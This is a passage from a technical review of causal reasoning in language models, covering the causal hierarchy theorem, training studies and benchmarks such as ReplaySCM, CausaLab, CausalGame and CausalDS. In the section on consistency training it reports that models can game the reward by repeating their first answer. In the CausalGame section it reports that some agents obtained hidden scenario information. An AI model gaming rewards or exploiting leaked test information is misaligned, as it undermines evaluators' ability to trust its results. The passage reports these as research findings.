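A video can leave a counterfactual question open, as with the two balls whose masses nobody could infer. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are the rule, in a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. Write L₁(M) for all the answers that a structural causal model M gives to questions of association, such as P(recovery | treatment). Write L₂(M) for its answers about interventions, such as P(recovery | do(treatment)), and L₃(M) for its counterfactual answers. For almost every M,

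- some other causal model M′ has L₁(M′) = L₁(M) but L₂(M′) ≠ L₂(M);
- some other causal model M″ has L₂(M″) = L₂(M) but L₃(M″) ≠ L₃(M).

"Almost every" means that a model with randomly chosen probabilities has zero probability of being an exception. The hospital example illustrates both parts, since its records are consistent with effects of both +0.10 and −0.20, and its perfect trial is consistent with two populations in which treatment would have saved different numbers of people.

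*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that the first part has no exceptions, so without causal assumptions, observational data never settle every question about interventions. The second part has a few exceptions. For example, if every treated patient in a trial recovered, then every untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with treatment.

The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of worlds in which a description of fixed length answers every observational question, but the information needed to answer interventional questions grows with the square of the number of variables. A system trained only to predict observations in these worlds would not need to learn most of what determines the effects of actions.

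None of this proves that a language model trained on text must fail, because text includes reports of experiments, and most of the written test questions state the causal model. The theorem does apply when a language model is given the raw records of an unfamiliar world without a causal graph, and training cannot then supply the information missing from those records.

When the causal model is stated in full, questions about association can even be harder than questions about intervention, as GPT-5.4-mini's scores suggested. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* that a question about an observation then requires working backwards from the evidence to its likely causes.

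### What an agent that adapts well must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, approach the problem from the other end. They assume an agent that makes good decisions after its world changes, and prove what it must have learned. The agent receives a description of the change, such as "all patients on this ward have had the drug", and has to choose well without retraining. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own. For every change σ in a large set, the regret must be at most δ:

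E[utility of the agent's policy under σ] ≥ E[utility of the best policy under σ] − δ.

If δ is zero, the agent's decisions almost always determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If δ is small, they determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

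The proof uses the point at which the best decision changes. Suppose a hospital planner must predict whether a patient will recover, and scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. We tell her that the staff will treat the patient with probability q, and that otherwise something will prevent recovery. The chance of recovery is 0.65q, so a perfect planner starts predicting recovery once q passes 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77. If the staff instead withhold treatment with probability q, and something otherwise prevents recovery, she switches at 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. From these two switching points we can calculate the recovery probabilities, 0.65 and 0.55, and their difference, the treatment effect of +0.10, without asking her anything about causes. If she believed the graph with an effect of −0.20, she would switch at 1.00 for treatment and about 0.71 for no treatment.

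If the planner makes small errors, with a regret of up to 0.1, she could switch anywhere between 0.69 and 0.85 in the first case and between 0.82 and 1.00 in the second. The implied recovery rates are 0.59 to 0.72 with treatment and 0.50 to 0.61 without it. These ranges overlap, so we can no longer conclude from her decisions that treatment helps. Richens and Everitt likewise find that weak causal links can disappear from the recovered graph when regret is above zero.

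The assumptions are demanding, because the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in its environment, including those it cannot observe, and with random mixtures of these interventions. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls it unnatural that the agent is told about each intervention, since real agents have to detect changes with their own senses. Richens and Everitt have a good reply, which is that an agent that copes without being told could ignore the description, so it must have learned at least as much as an agent that is told.

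The original theorem also excludes agents whose decisions affect the outcome through the environment, so it covers a planner who predicts recovery but not a doctor whose treatment affects it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue sequences of up to n subgoals in an environment they can fully observe. If such an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, its choices reveal the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

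√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For n = 51, δ = 0 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. For P = 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. A capable agent therefore need not have learned about rare events, which may matter most in policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals cover only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

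These theorems do not establish that capable language models already understand causes, though they are sometimes read as evidence for it. Nobody has shown that a language model meets the regret bound over so wide a range of changes, and a high score on CLadder covers only a few graphs and one style of question. The theorems also concern information implicit in an agent's decisions, and do not imply that the agent could explain it. The causal model that Richens and Everitt recover determines the answers to questions about associations and interventions, but not counterfactuals.

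### Training on programs with hidden inputs

Researchers have mainly tried two ways of training language models to reason about causes. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce correct answers, often with worked solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Generators can supply questions for both methods, but a model may learn patterns in the generator's questions instead of causal reasoning.

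Vashishtha and colleagues compared the two methods on three small versions of Qwen2.5. They trained the models on short if-else programs with a hidden input and then tested them on other types of program as well. The table gives exact-match scores for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Type of program | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with if-else branches (as in training) | 14% | 59% | 68% |
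| Longer, with nested branches | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| Three hidden inputs | 18% | 23% | 36% |
| "While" loops | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training on every new type of program, at every model size. It also improved accuracy on word problems with a hidden fee or quantity, where supervised training did not help. Vashishtha and colleagues write that once the structure of the task changed, supervised training brought smaller gains and in most cases did harm. That description is too harsh for programs with three hidden inputs, where supervised training raised the scores of all three models.

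The word problems are the best evidence that reinforcement learning taught a general skill, because they contain no code. But like the training programs, each one hides a number that the solver must recover from a total. Practice at careful calculation could also explain part of the gain. To test this, researchers could train a second model on the same programs with the hidden number disclosed. If it improved as much on the word problems, the first model's gain would not be due to better abduction.

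Lu and colleagues found a narrower advantage for reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen2.5 models complete descriptions of random causal models with ten variables and asked for probabilities correct to within about 0.01. When they trained and tested on the same level of question, reinforcement learning beat supervised training on association and intervention questions, but only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. It did worse than supervised training on counterfactual questions at every size. The models they examined never tried to infer the hidden noise, before or after training, and hints about how to do so made little difference.

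The two results are compatible if reinforcement learning mainly strengthens skills a model already has. It can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. A small model will occasionally find a hidden number between 2 and 8, but may almost never complete a long probability calculation over two versions of a ten-variable world. Lu and colleagues' smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, rarely succeeded when it worked through the steps. After training, it stopped showing its work and guessed.

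### Training on many kinds of question

Dai and colleagues used supervised training on 66,603 UniCo questions with solutions from three larger models, keeping only solutions that reached the right answer. On new questions of the 18 trained types, average accuracy rose from 24% to 51% for Qwen3-4B, from 25% to 53% for Qwen3-8B and from 24% to 38% for Olmo-3-7B, an average gain of 22.9 percentage points. The test questions came from the same generator, so this gain alone doesn't show whether the models improved at causal reasoning or became familiar with UniCo.

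Seven outside benchmarks provide a better test. On these, Dai and colleagues report that training on UniCo gives scores 8.1 points above the average for two rival training sets, CDCR and CauGym. The gain over the untrained models is almost the same, at 8.0 points, and the margin over the better rival for each model is 5.6 points.

| Benchmark | Untrained | CDCR | CauGym | UniCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
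| CLadder | 75% | 83% | 77% | 81% |
| CaLM (causal calculations) | 60% | 52% | 67% | 74% |
| Programs and word problems with hidden inputs | 60% | 37% | 70% | 80% |
| Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations) | 33% | 40% | 38% | 43% |
| CounterBench | 66% | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| BBEH (everyday causal judgement) | 47% | 47% | 50% | 55% |
| Com² (everyday causal judgement) | 76% | 70% | 77% | 78% |

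CDCR illustrates the effect of familiarity with a generator. CDCR, which is built from CLadder questions, raised Qwen3-8B's score on CLadder by 8 points but lowered its score on hidden-input problems by 23. UniCo produced gains on all seven benchmarks, including 20 points on the hidden-input problems. Memorised templates cannot easily explain that gain, because those problems are very different from UniCo's own probability questions. Gains were less even for Olmo-3-7B, which improved by only one point on CounterBench and lost one on Com².

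Training on varied questions seems to have helped. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 training questions, Dai and colleagues wrote all the questions in one form, such as mathematical notation or code. Accuracy rose by 20.4 points on questions in the same form, but by only 7.6 points on the other forms. A mixture of forms and causal levels raised accuracy by 23.7 points on average. Limiting the share of causally naive questions mattered less, since accuracy on UniCo's test was 1.7 points lower without the limit.

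Dai and colleagues also claim that UniCo gives models a "causal mindset" in other fields. They tested this by altering a model's reasoning partway through and checking whether the later steps and the answer responded coherently. On medical questions, Qwen3-4B passed 31% of the time before training and 95% afterwards. The improvement is large, but another language model judged the reasoning, and the training solutions may have taught only a more orderly style. A useful comparison would be a model trained on as many ordinary mathematics problems, with solutions by the same three larger models. If that model improved as much, the causal content would not explain the improvement.

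### Simulators that grow

In CauSim, a language model writes Python simulators one variable at a time, checking that the program still works after each addition. Models make more mistakes when they try to write a large simulator all at once. Astorga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on simulators with two, four, six and then eight variables. At each size, the model attempted the questions and then learned from its own correct solutions. Increasing the size gradually worked better than training on the same total number of questions about only the smallest or only the largest simulators.

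The training simulators had nonsense variable names, as some CLadder questions do. Astorga and colleagues then tested the model on new simulators, some with nonsense variable names and others with medical ones.

| Model | Nonsense names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 15% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 26% | 40% |
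| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 61% |

The trained model came close to GPT-5.5 on nonsense simulators but scored only half as much on medical ones. All four untrained models did better with medical names than with nonsense names, while the trained model did worse. Training raised the score by 24 points on nonsense simulators and 13 points on medical ones. A purely general skill should have raised both scores by similar amounts, so perhaps half of the larger gain depended on familiarity with the training material.

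GPT-5 wrote even the medical simulators, using the same procedure. The trained model also improved on more independent tests, which used problems derived from school mathematics and three published networks of probabilities. A stricter control would hold out an entire way of building simulators, for example by training on programs written by GPT-5 and testing on programs written by human modellers. Astorga and colleagues varied which model wrote the training simulators, and found that Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from simulators it had written itself as from GPT-5's.

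CauSim's scoring is also lenient when the evidence allows several counterfactual outcomes. It accepts any one of them, whereas Vashishtha and colleagues required the complete set for an exact match. A model could therefore do well on CauSim by assuming one value for the hidden noise that fits the evidence, without learning to recognise that other answers are possible.

### Training without an answer key

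Real policy questions have no simulator to supply the answer, so Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, tried to use a model's consistency instead. In their method, double counterfactual consistency, the model answers a question, answers it again after a change, and answers it a third time after undoing the change. The egg seller earns $18 when she bakes with 4 eggs and $14 when she bakes with 6, so returning to 4 should give $18 again. If the first and third answers differ, at least one of them is wrong.

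Lin and colleagues used this check to measure consistency, to discard inconsistent answers and try again, and to provide a reward in training. Both discarding answers and training with the reward improved accuracy on mathematics questions with an added condition. On altered programming questions, the check helped the Llama models but harmed others, and on ordinary mathematics questions it made little difference.

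When the check is used as a reward, a model can easily learn to cheat by repeating its first answer at the third step. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained for too long. They recommend stopping early or, where cheating is a concern, generating the three steps separately. A model could also pass by answering $18, $99 and $18, even if $99 is wrong, because nothing checks the middle answer. Where a simulator can compute the correct middle answer, comparing it with the model's would show whether consistency training improves predictions about the change or only the ability to undo it.

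### When observations and experiments disagree

A hospital director might give an adviser both ordinary patient records, in which treatment looks harmful, and the results of a small trial in which it helps. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, studied a simplified version of this problem. He trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on numerical records from simulated worlds. In each of 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. A network saw a few records and then predicted Y for several settings of X, so its predictions should have risen with X.

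| Records the network saw | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

We would expect the poor result with observations alone from the causal hierarchy theorem, since the records cannot reveal the direction of the effect when the confounder is hidden, so asking more questions about interventions in training did not help. The mixed case is more worrying, because the network was given experimental evidence and still often followed the correlation. Doubling the number of intervention records did not solve the problem. When Xun erased the observations at test time without retraining the network, it got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds.

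Xun concludes that the network had learned to use interventions but that the observations stopped it from doing so. But the true effect was positive in every training world, so a network could also have succeeded by always predicting a positive effect. Xun checked this with causal models taken from CLadder, where effects can have either sign. In 27 worlds with a negative effect, the network trained only on interventions predicted a positive one 24 times, and the network trained on mixed records did so 25 times. Erasing the observations may therefore have worked partly because the network then predicted positive effects by default.

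He then retrained both networks on worlds in which the effect was equally likely to be positive or negative. The other training studies need this kind of control, because it removes a regularity that a network could use instead of reasoning. In new worlds from the same generator, the predictions of the network trained only on interventions now followed the true direction of the effect, while those of the network trained on both kinds of record were nearly flat. On CLadder's causal models, however, both networks were still biased towards positive effects almost as strongly as before.

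## Worlds whose rules the model must discover by experiment

Xun chose every record his networks received. Real investigators have to decide which experiments to run, when to stop and what the results mean. Several tests from 2026 give language models more of this work. In the least demanding test, the model only explains experiments the tester has already run. In others it chooses the experiments itself, and in the most demanding it also has to notice that its records leave out the cases that ended badly.

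### Rules that must survive new interventions

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) contains 1,300 problems, each based on a hidden structural causal model with six to ten variables that take the value 0 or 1. Three of the variables, the roots, have no causes inside the system, and each of the others follows a logical rule. The language model sees at least eight tables of results, each recorded with or without an intervention, and normally has to write a rule for every variable that is not a root. A program then runs those rules in eight new situations and compares the results with the true ones.

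Batzoglou illustrates the marking with one root, R, and one other variable, Y.

| Intervention | R | Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set R to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule "Y is the opposite of R" reproduces both rows, while "Y equals R" gets Y wrong in both. Now suppose a second root, S, was 0 in both rows. The rule "Y is 1 exactly when R and S are both 0" then fits the table equally well. It disagrees with the first rule only when R is 0 and S is 1, where the first rule gives Y = 1 and the second gives Y = 0. An intervention that creates this situation would expose a model that had picked the wrong rule, but the model could not have worked out which rule was right from the two rows alone.

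Under the strict score, a model succeeds on a problem only if its rules reproduce every result it was shown and every new one.

| | Order shown: fits the evidence | Order shown: strict success | Order hidden: fits the evidence | Order hidden: strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 34.4% | 62.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 29.2% | 41.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 26.0% | 18.4% | 12.0% |
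| Direct search for rules | 98.0% | 59.6% | 90.0% | 53.6% |
| Statistical search for causes, then rules | 99.6% | 59.6% | 99.6% | 62.0% |

"Order shown" means that the prompt lists the variables so that each can depend only on those listed before it. The last two rows show fairly simple search programs, which succeed about 60% of the time.

Even these programs fail on roughly four problems in ten, although they nearly always find rules that fit the evidence. The evidence often permits several sets of rules, as in the example with S, and the program settles on a wrong one. Some of GPT-5.4's failures have the same cause. When its rules did fit the evidence, they also passed every new intervention 56% of the time with the order shown and 47% with it hidden, not far below the programs' rate. Its main weakness is that it often finds no rules that fit the evidence.

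Batzoglou checked this by adding tables until none of the alternative rules found by models or search programs still fitted. After that, whenever a language model's rules fitted the evidence, they also passed every test on the new interventions.

The 34.4% and 29.2% come from two pools of 250 problems that share only 100 hidden systems, so the difference between them is not purely the effect of hiding the order. The matched versions use the same 100 systems and the same new interventions, and differ only in what the prompt discloses. On these, hiding the order cut the share of systems for which Claude Opus 4.6 found rules that fit the evidence from 58% to 28%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share from 37% to 11%. GPT-5.4's share went from 58% to 62%, so it apparently did not need the order to fit the evidence.

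GPT-5.4 did need to know which variables were the roots. When the prompt hid that too, it fitted the evidence for 8% of the systems and had strict success on 2%, while the search programs still reached 53% and 56%.

Models did much better when they started with a set of rules that fit the evidence. In one version of the task, the model receives such a set and must propose a different one that also fits, plus an experiment that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 95% of these problems with the order hidden, so it can evidently identify a decisive experiment once it is given a hypothesis to compare with.

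Batzoglou ran the models between February and April 2026 and did not let them use code. The comparison with search programs therefore tests their unaided reasoning, since a model allowed to use code could try to write such a program itself.

### An invented laboratory

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model run the experiments. In each world, properties of a crystal, such as temperature and radiation, affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency through hidden equations. The program draws new equations for every world, so knowledge of real crystals doesn't help. The model reads records of earlier crystals, and can then adjust one property at a time on a test crystal to see what changes. Finally, it has to predict the frequency of another crystal, given its other properties. Along the way, it writes down which arrows it thinks the causal graph contains and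 what equation it thinks determines the frequency.

The laboratory's interventions are weaker than Pearl's do(X = x). Suppose temperature equals 20 plus twice the radiation, and radiation is 10, so temperature is 40. An agent that enters 50 for temperature replaces only the constant 20, so temperature becomes 70, whereas do(temperature = 50) would make it 50.

Yang and colleagues mark the agent's graph with a score called F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's arrows that really exist, and recall is the share of the real arrows that the agent found:

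F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is 1 for a perfect graph and 0 if no arrow is right. The table shows how GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, did on 50 worlds with six variables when it reasoned at length.

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records, no experiments | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 records, up to 20 experiments | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
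| No records, up to 20 experiments | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

With records alone, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its F1 for finding the graph's arrows was only 0.471. This is possible because the prediction requires only the arrows that lead into the frequency, which are roughly three of the about nine in each world. A model that finds those three and no others has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. GPT-5.2 found all the arrows into the frequency and hardly any others.

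To see what it missed, suppose that frequency equals 100 plus three times the temperature, and temperature depends on radiation as before. If the display shows a temperature of 70, the frequency must be 310, and calculating it doesn't require the arrow from radiation to temperature. But predicting the effect of raising the radiation by 10 does. Temperature would rise by 20 and frequency by 60, whereas a model without the arrow would predict no change in either. *CausaLab*'s final question never requires such a prediction, because the agent can read all the other properties off the display.

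Yang and colleagues treat the gap as evidence that the agent predicts without understanding. That interpretation is a little too harsh for GPT-5.2, which drew no false arrows in this condition. According to the instructions, frequency is always an effect, so the direction of any arrow into it was known in advance. The records alone may not have been enough to determine the direction of the other arrows, so leaving them out could have been right. F1 penalises a missing arrow equally whether the agent omitted it out of caution or overlooked it.

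The results without any records are harder to interpret. In four-variable worlds, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly every time after at most three experiments, yet the frequency equations it wrote down scored only 0.34 on their coefficients. A model is unlikely to keep getting the number right from the wrong equation, so GPT-5.2 had probably worked out more than it wrote down. If so, the low F1 in the last row of the table is partly due to incomplete written hypotheses.

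Adding experiments to the records greatly improved the graph. Correct predictions fell from 92% to 80%, but this is a difference of six worlds out of 50, so it may be due to chance.

### Stopping too early

Agents often stopped experimenting well before they had to. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, left about half of its allowed experiments unused. It did so in both successful and failed runs, so stopping early cannot fully explain the failures. Failed runs differed more clearly in their final hypothesis, which usually contradicted data the agent had already collected.

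Explicitly telling the model to check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised accuracy in four-variable worlds from 48% to 60%. The model got the right answer in 30 worlds instead of 24, which is encouraging but could easily be luck. Larger models may also need the reminder less, since GPT-5.2 got 94% right on these worlds without it, though its accuracy fell as the worlds grew, to 64% with seven variables.

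Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of experiments instead of letting it choose its own. Correct predictions in the four-variable worlds rose from 48% to 90%, while the F1 score for its graph fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73. They conclude that supplied experiments cannot replace an agent's own choices, but the gain in correct predictions suggests that supplied experiments can do so when the main goal is prediction.

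*Causal Discovery Bench* (November 2026) also finds that agents choose experiments badly. Its agents investigate artificial worlds with limited resources and no helpful variable names. Of the errors that the researchers could attribute to a cause, 94.4% in linear worlds and 84.5% in nonlinear ones came from the design of the experiments rather than the later inference. However, in 80% of the linear cases with stored observations, the agent already had enough data to identify the direct causes but never built an estimator to do so. Perhaps these agents designed poor experiments partly because they had not analysed the data they already had.

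### Choosing the most informative experiment

A standard way to choose the next experiment in statistics is to pick the one whose outcome is expected to reveal the most about which hypothesis is true. In the earlier example, suppose that the two rules for Y, with and without S, seem equally likely. Setting R to 1 gives Y = 0 under both rules, so we would learn nothing. Setting S to 1 and R to 0 gives a different result under each rule, so it shows which one is true and provides one bit of information. Setting only S to 1, and leaving R to be 0 half the time, provides half a bit on average.

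In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a language model proposes possible mechanisms, and ordinary statistical software estimates how probable each one is, given the data so far. The software then runs the experiment for which the leading candidates' predictions differ most. If even the best candidate predicts badly, the language model proposes new ones. The method needed fewer experiments than several alternatives to predict the behaviour of simulated chemical reactions, blood glucose and a neuron. Letting the language model revise its proposals repeatedly is sensible, because *ReplaySCM* found that models struggle to produce rules that fit in one attempt.

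Conventional algorithms can also beat language models that work alone. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave agents a limited number of interventions to recover a causal graph. PC, a decades-old algorithm, had an F1 of 0.43 when combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions, compared with 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.23 for GPT-5.4. PC drew few arrows, most of them correct, while the language models drew more and were wrong more often.

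Graphs drawn at random scored 0.24 on the same test, slightly more than GPT-5.4. The true graphs have so many arrows that randomly drawn arrows often match them. Deb and colleagues therefore present their results as a check on the test and plan to recalibrate it. More generally, the same F1 score can be good or worthless depending on how dense the graphs are.

F1 can also overstate how close a model is to a usable set of rules. On *ReplaySCM* with the order hidden, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.89 for identifying each variable's causes, but it got the causes of every variable right in only 28% of the systems. It got the causes right for 74% of individual variables, but each system has three to seven variables that need a rule, so most systems had at least one error. A single wrong rule can make the predictions wrong for all the variables that depend on it.

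### Learning from the drones that return

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent misleading evidence. The agent designs drones by deciding how much armour to put on each of seven parts, including the engine, wings and antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches. It then submits one design, and the score is the share of 1,000 such drones that survive. The main difficulty is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived. In most of the 14 scenarios, the agent can inspect damage only on drones that come back.

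In the antenna scenario, storms often destroy the drone's antenna. A working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. In the simulator's equations, an undamaged antenna adds 75 percentage points to the chance of detection, while a destroyed one cuts the basic chance to less than a third. The best design therefore leaves the antenna unarmoured so that storms can destroy it, and about 82% of drones built this way survive.

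An example with invented numbers shows why an agent might do the opposite. Suppose that storms break the antennas of 60 drones out of 100, and that 90% of the drones with broken antennas return but only 20% of the others do. Armour that kept every antenna intact would reduce the number that return from 62 to 20. But the designer sees only the 62 that return, and 54 of them have broken antennas, so armour looks like the obvious improvement.

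Chen and colleagues print one session in which an agent escaped the trap. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, first doubled the antenna's armour from 10 to 20, and 6 of 10 drones survived. That was fewer than it had predicted, so it tried no armour, and 17 of 20 survived. It inferred that the signals were attracting the enemy, and 82.5% of its final fleet survived. In another session, MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, raised the armour from 5 to 15, and only 9 of 20 drones survived. It concluded that other parts needed more armour too and never tried zero, and 53.2% of its final fleet survived.

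Another group of scenarios relies on a hidden confounder. Electromagnetic interference causes drone losses, and the solution is shielding. The interference happens to be strongest in the low zones, so drones that fly low are lost more often, which wrongly suggests that they need better engines to fly higher.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since replaced by newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, 68.0%, compared with calculated optima of 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Submitting the starting design unchanged gave 49.0%, and choosing armour at random gave 52.0%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Some agents obtained hidden information about the scenarios during early runs, but Chen and colleagues closed the leak before collecting these results.

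The average understates how well the best agents solved the basic puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 74% and 85% on the six antenna scenarios, but survival rates of 31% and 27% on two other scenarios lowered its average. Every other model did about as badly on those two. In both, conditions change between the experiments and the final test. In one, for example, storms occur 70% of the time during the experiments and 30% of the time afterwards. The instructions do not mention this, and it is hard to see how an agent could have discovered it. Leaving out these two scenarios raises Claude Opus 4.5's average to 74%. Scores can also exceed the optima, as Grok 4.1 Fast's did when it reached 92.6% on one antenna scenario.

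### Did the agents know why their designs worked?

Each agent also had to explain its design, and language models judged the explanations. To earn full marks for causal reasoning, an agent had to describe the true mechanism, identify the misleading correlation and suggest a way to test its account. Only 5% to 7% of sessions received credit for causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that most successful designs came from trial and error.

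That may well be right, but the percentage is probably too low. Chen and colleagues print the judges' comments on three sessions. In one, the judge gave zero for causal reasoning because it had not received the description of the true mechanism to compare the explanation with. If this happened often, some agents' scores were lower than they should have been. The three judges also agreed only moderately about causal reasoning, partly because so many of the scores were zero.

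To avoid relying on judges, Chen and colleagues looked at the designs that agents tried in the antenna scenarios. In 9.7% of sessions, an agent tested a design with little or no antenna armour and then submitted one with much more. An agent that understood why the weak antenna helped would be unlikely to do this. They also counted it as a failure that 74.4% of agents tried no more than two values for at least one part. This measure is less convincing, because holding some parts fixed while varying others is good experimental practice.

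Removing the survivorship bias raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%. The agents could therefore search for a good design reasonably well when the records were representative, and much of their difficulty came from failing to correct for the missing drones.

### Good predictions from wrong rules

If an agent has tried a design on many drones and conditions stay the same, it can predict the next fleet's survival rate from the one it observed, without knowing the right mechanism. *CausalGame* gives some evidence that understanding the mechanism still helps. Chen and colleagues looked at designs with survival rates of 75% to 85% in the experiments. In the final test, survival rose by 3.0 points when the judges had credited the agent with causal reasoning and fell by 4.5 points when they had not. An agent that picks the best of several small batches will often pick a lucky one, and knowing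 why a design should work may protect against this. But the comparison rests on a small group, because the judges gave this credit in few sessions.

Knowing the mechanism matters more when the action or the conditions are new. Suppose someone told the drone designer that storms would become rarer. If it knew how weather, armour and detection were connected, it could calculate a new design before sending out another drone, whereas a designer that had relied on trial and error would have to start again. *CausalGame* does not test this because it changes the weather without telling the agent. The agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem does receive a description of each change.

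Rewarding agents for the correct graph instead can mislead in the other direction. Murphy reports several laws that automated systems inferred for simulated reactions after 15 experiments. In one reaction, the speed depends only on the amount of enzyme and the concentration of one substance. A rival system's law included both, plus five irrelevant quantities such as temperature and acidity. Scored as a graph, this law would have a precision of 2/7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.44, which is close to GPT-5.2's 0.47 in the laboratory. But the irrelevant quantities had so little effect in the formula that its predictions easily met the test's standard for accuracy. Murphy's own system used only the two correct quantities but failed that standard, because it had chosen a curve that levels off at high concentrations when the true one keeps rising.

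Murphy scores predictions about new experiments and does not require the one true mechanism, partly because different mechanisms can imply the same effects. *ReplaySCM* similarly accepts any rules that give the right results. The value of such a score depends on which experiments the tester includes. For example, rules that are wrong only when R is 0 and S is 1 will pass every test that leaves out this case. In *ACED-Bench* (2026), agents investigate hidden worlds described as scientific scenarios. Its evaluator has the full causal model, so testers can include such cases.

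## Data analysis with a hidden causal model, and knowing when not to answer

Policy analysts often cannot run experiments. They receive a spreadsheet, an account of where it came from and a question, and sometimes the right reply is that the data cannot answer it. Leban and colleagues built *CausalDS* to put language-model agents in this position. A hidden structural causal model generates the data, so the testers know the true effect and whether the supplied data are enough to determine it.

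### Irrigation and soil erosion

To make a test world, or scene, a program picks a causal graph from a catalogue of small patterns, sometimes joining several. A language model gives the variables names from a real field and writes a story that implies every arrow in the graph. A language model also checks the story for missing arrows and accidental extra ones. The program then chooses equations and generates a table of data. The agent gets the story and the table and can run code, but never sees the graph or the equations.

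In one scene, farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy for irrigation. They irrigate if the subsidy is large enough and their subsoil is permeable. Irrigation increases soil erosion, and permeability also affects erosion directly. Nobody has measured permeability, so it is a hidden confounder. The subsidy is an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment (irrigation) and is connected with the outcome (erosion) only through the treatment.

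An instrument can reveal a treatment's effect on some units without revealing the average effect on all of them. Suppose that half the farms have permeable subsoil, and that all of these irrigate when the subsidy is high and none do when it is low. The other farms never irrigate. If a high subsidy raises average erosion across all farms by 1 tonne per hectare, irrigation must add an average of 2 tonnes per hectare on the permeable farms, because only they changed what they did. The data don't show what irrigation would do on the other farms. If it would add nothing there, the average treatment effect across all farms is 1 tonne per hectare, and if it would add 10 tonnes, the average is 6. More data of the same kind would not settle which is correct, so the average effect is not identifiable.

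The question for this scene asks which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect. An agent can also reply that no adjustment works but the effect is identifiable in some other way, or that it is not identifiable at all. The effect is not identifiable, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave that answer in all three attempts. Seven of the twelve agents wrongly answered every time that it was identifiable in some other way. One of them, Kimi K2.6, worked out that the instrument might reveal only a local effect, but then guessed that the question came from a course with a simpler answer key, reasoning that "the problem might not be that nuanced".

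Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same wrong answer by assuming that the relationships were linear. Nothing in the story supports this assumption, although economists sometimes assume that an effect is the same everywhere, in which case the 2 tonnes would apply to every farm. A government deciding whether to raise the subsidy would mainly want to know the effect on farms that respond to it, which can be worked out from the data. An adviser who explained this would be more useful than one who only declined to answer, but *CausalDS* gives no credit for the explanation.

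In many scenes, the table also leaves out some of the variables in the story and gives several noisy readings of each instead. In the hospital example, a set of unreliable blood tests would replace the severity column. A small share of the rows, 4% in the noisiest scenes, includes the true values, so the agent can learn how the readings relate to them. The program picks these rows to cover the full range of each variable, which weakens the correlations between variables. An agent that analyses only these rows can therefore find too small an effect. The noise makes effects harder to estimate but never changes whether they are identifiable.

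### Two exams

When an effect is not identifiable, the only correct answer in *CausalDS* is to abstain. Abstaining when the effect is identifiable counts as wrong. The pass rate covers decisions about whether to abstain, as well as questions with a discrete answer, such as the sign of an effect. An overall score, where lower is better, also includes the errors in the agent's estimates and 95% intervals.

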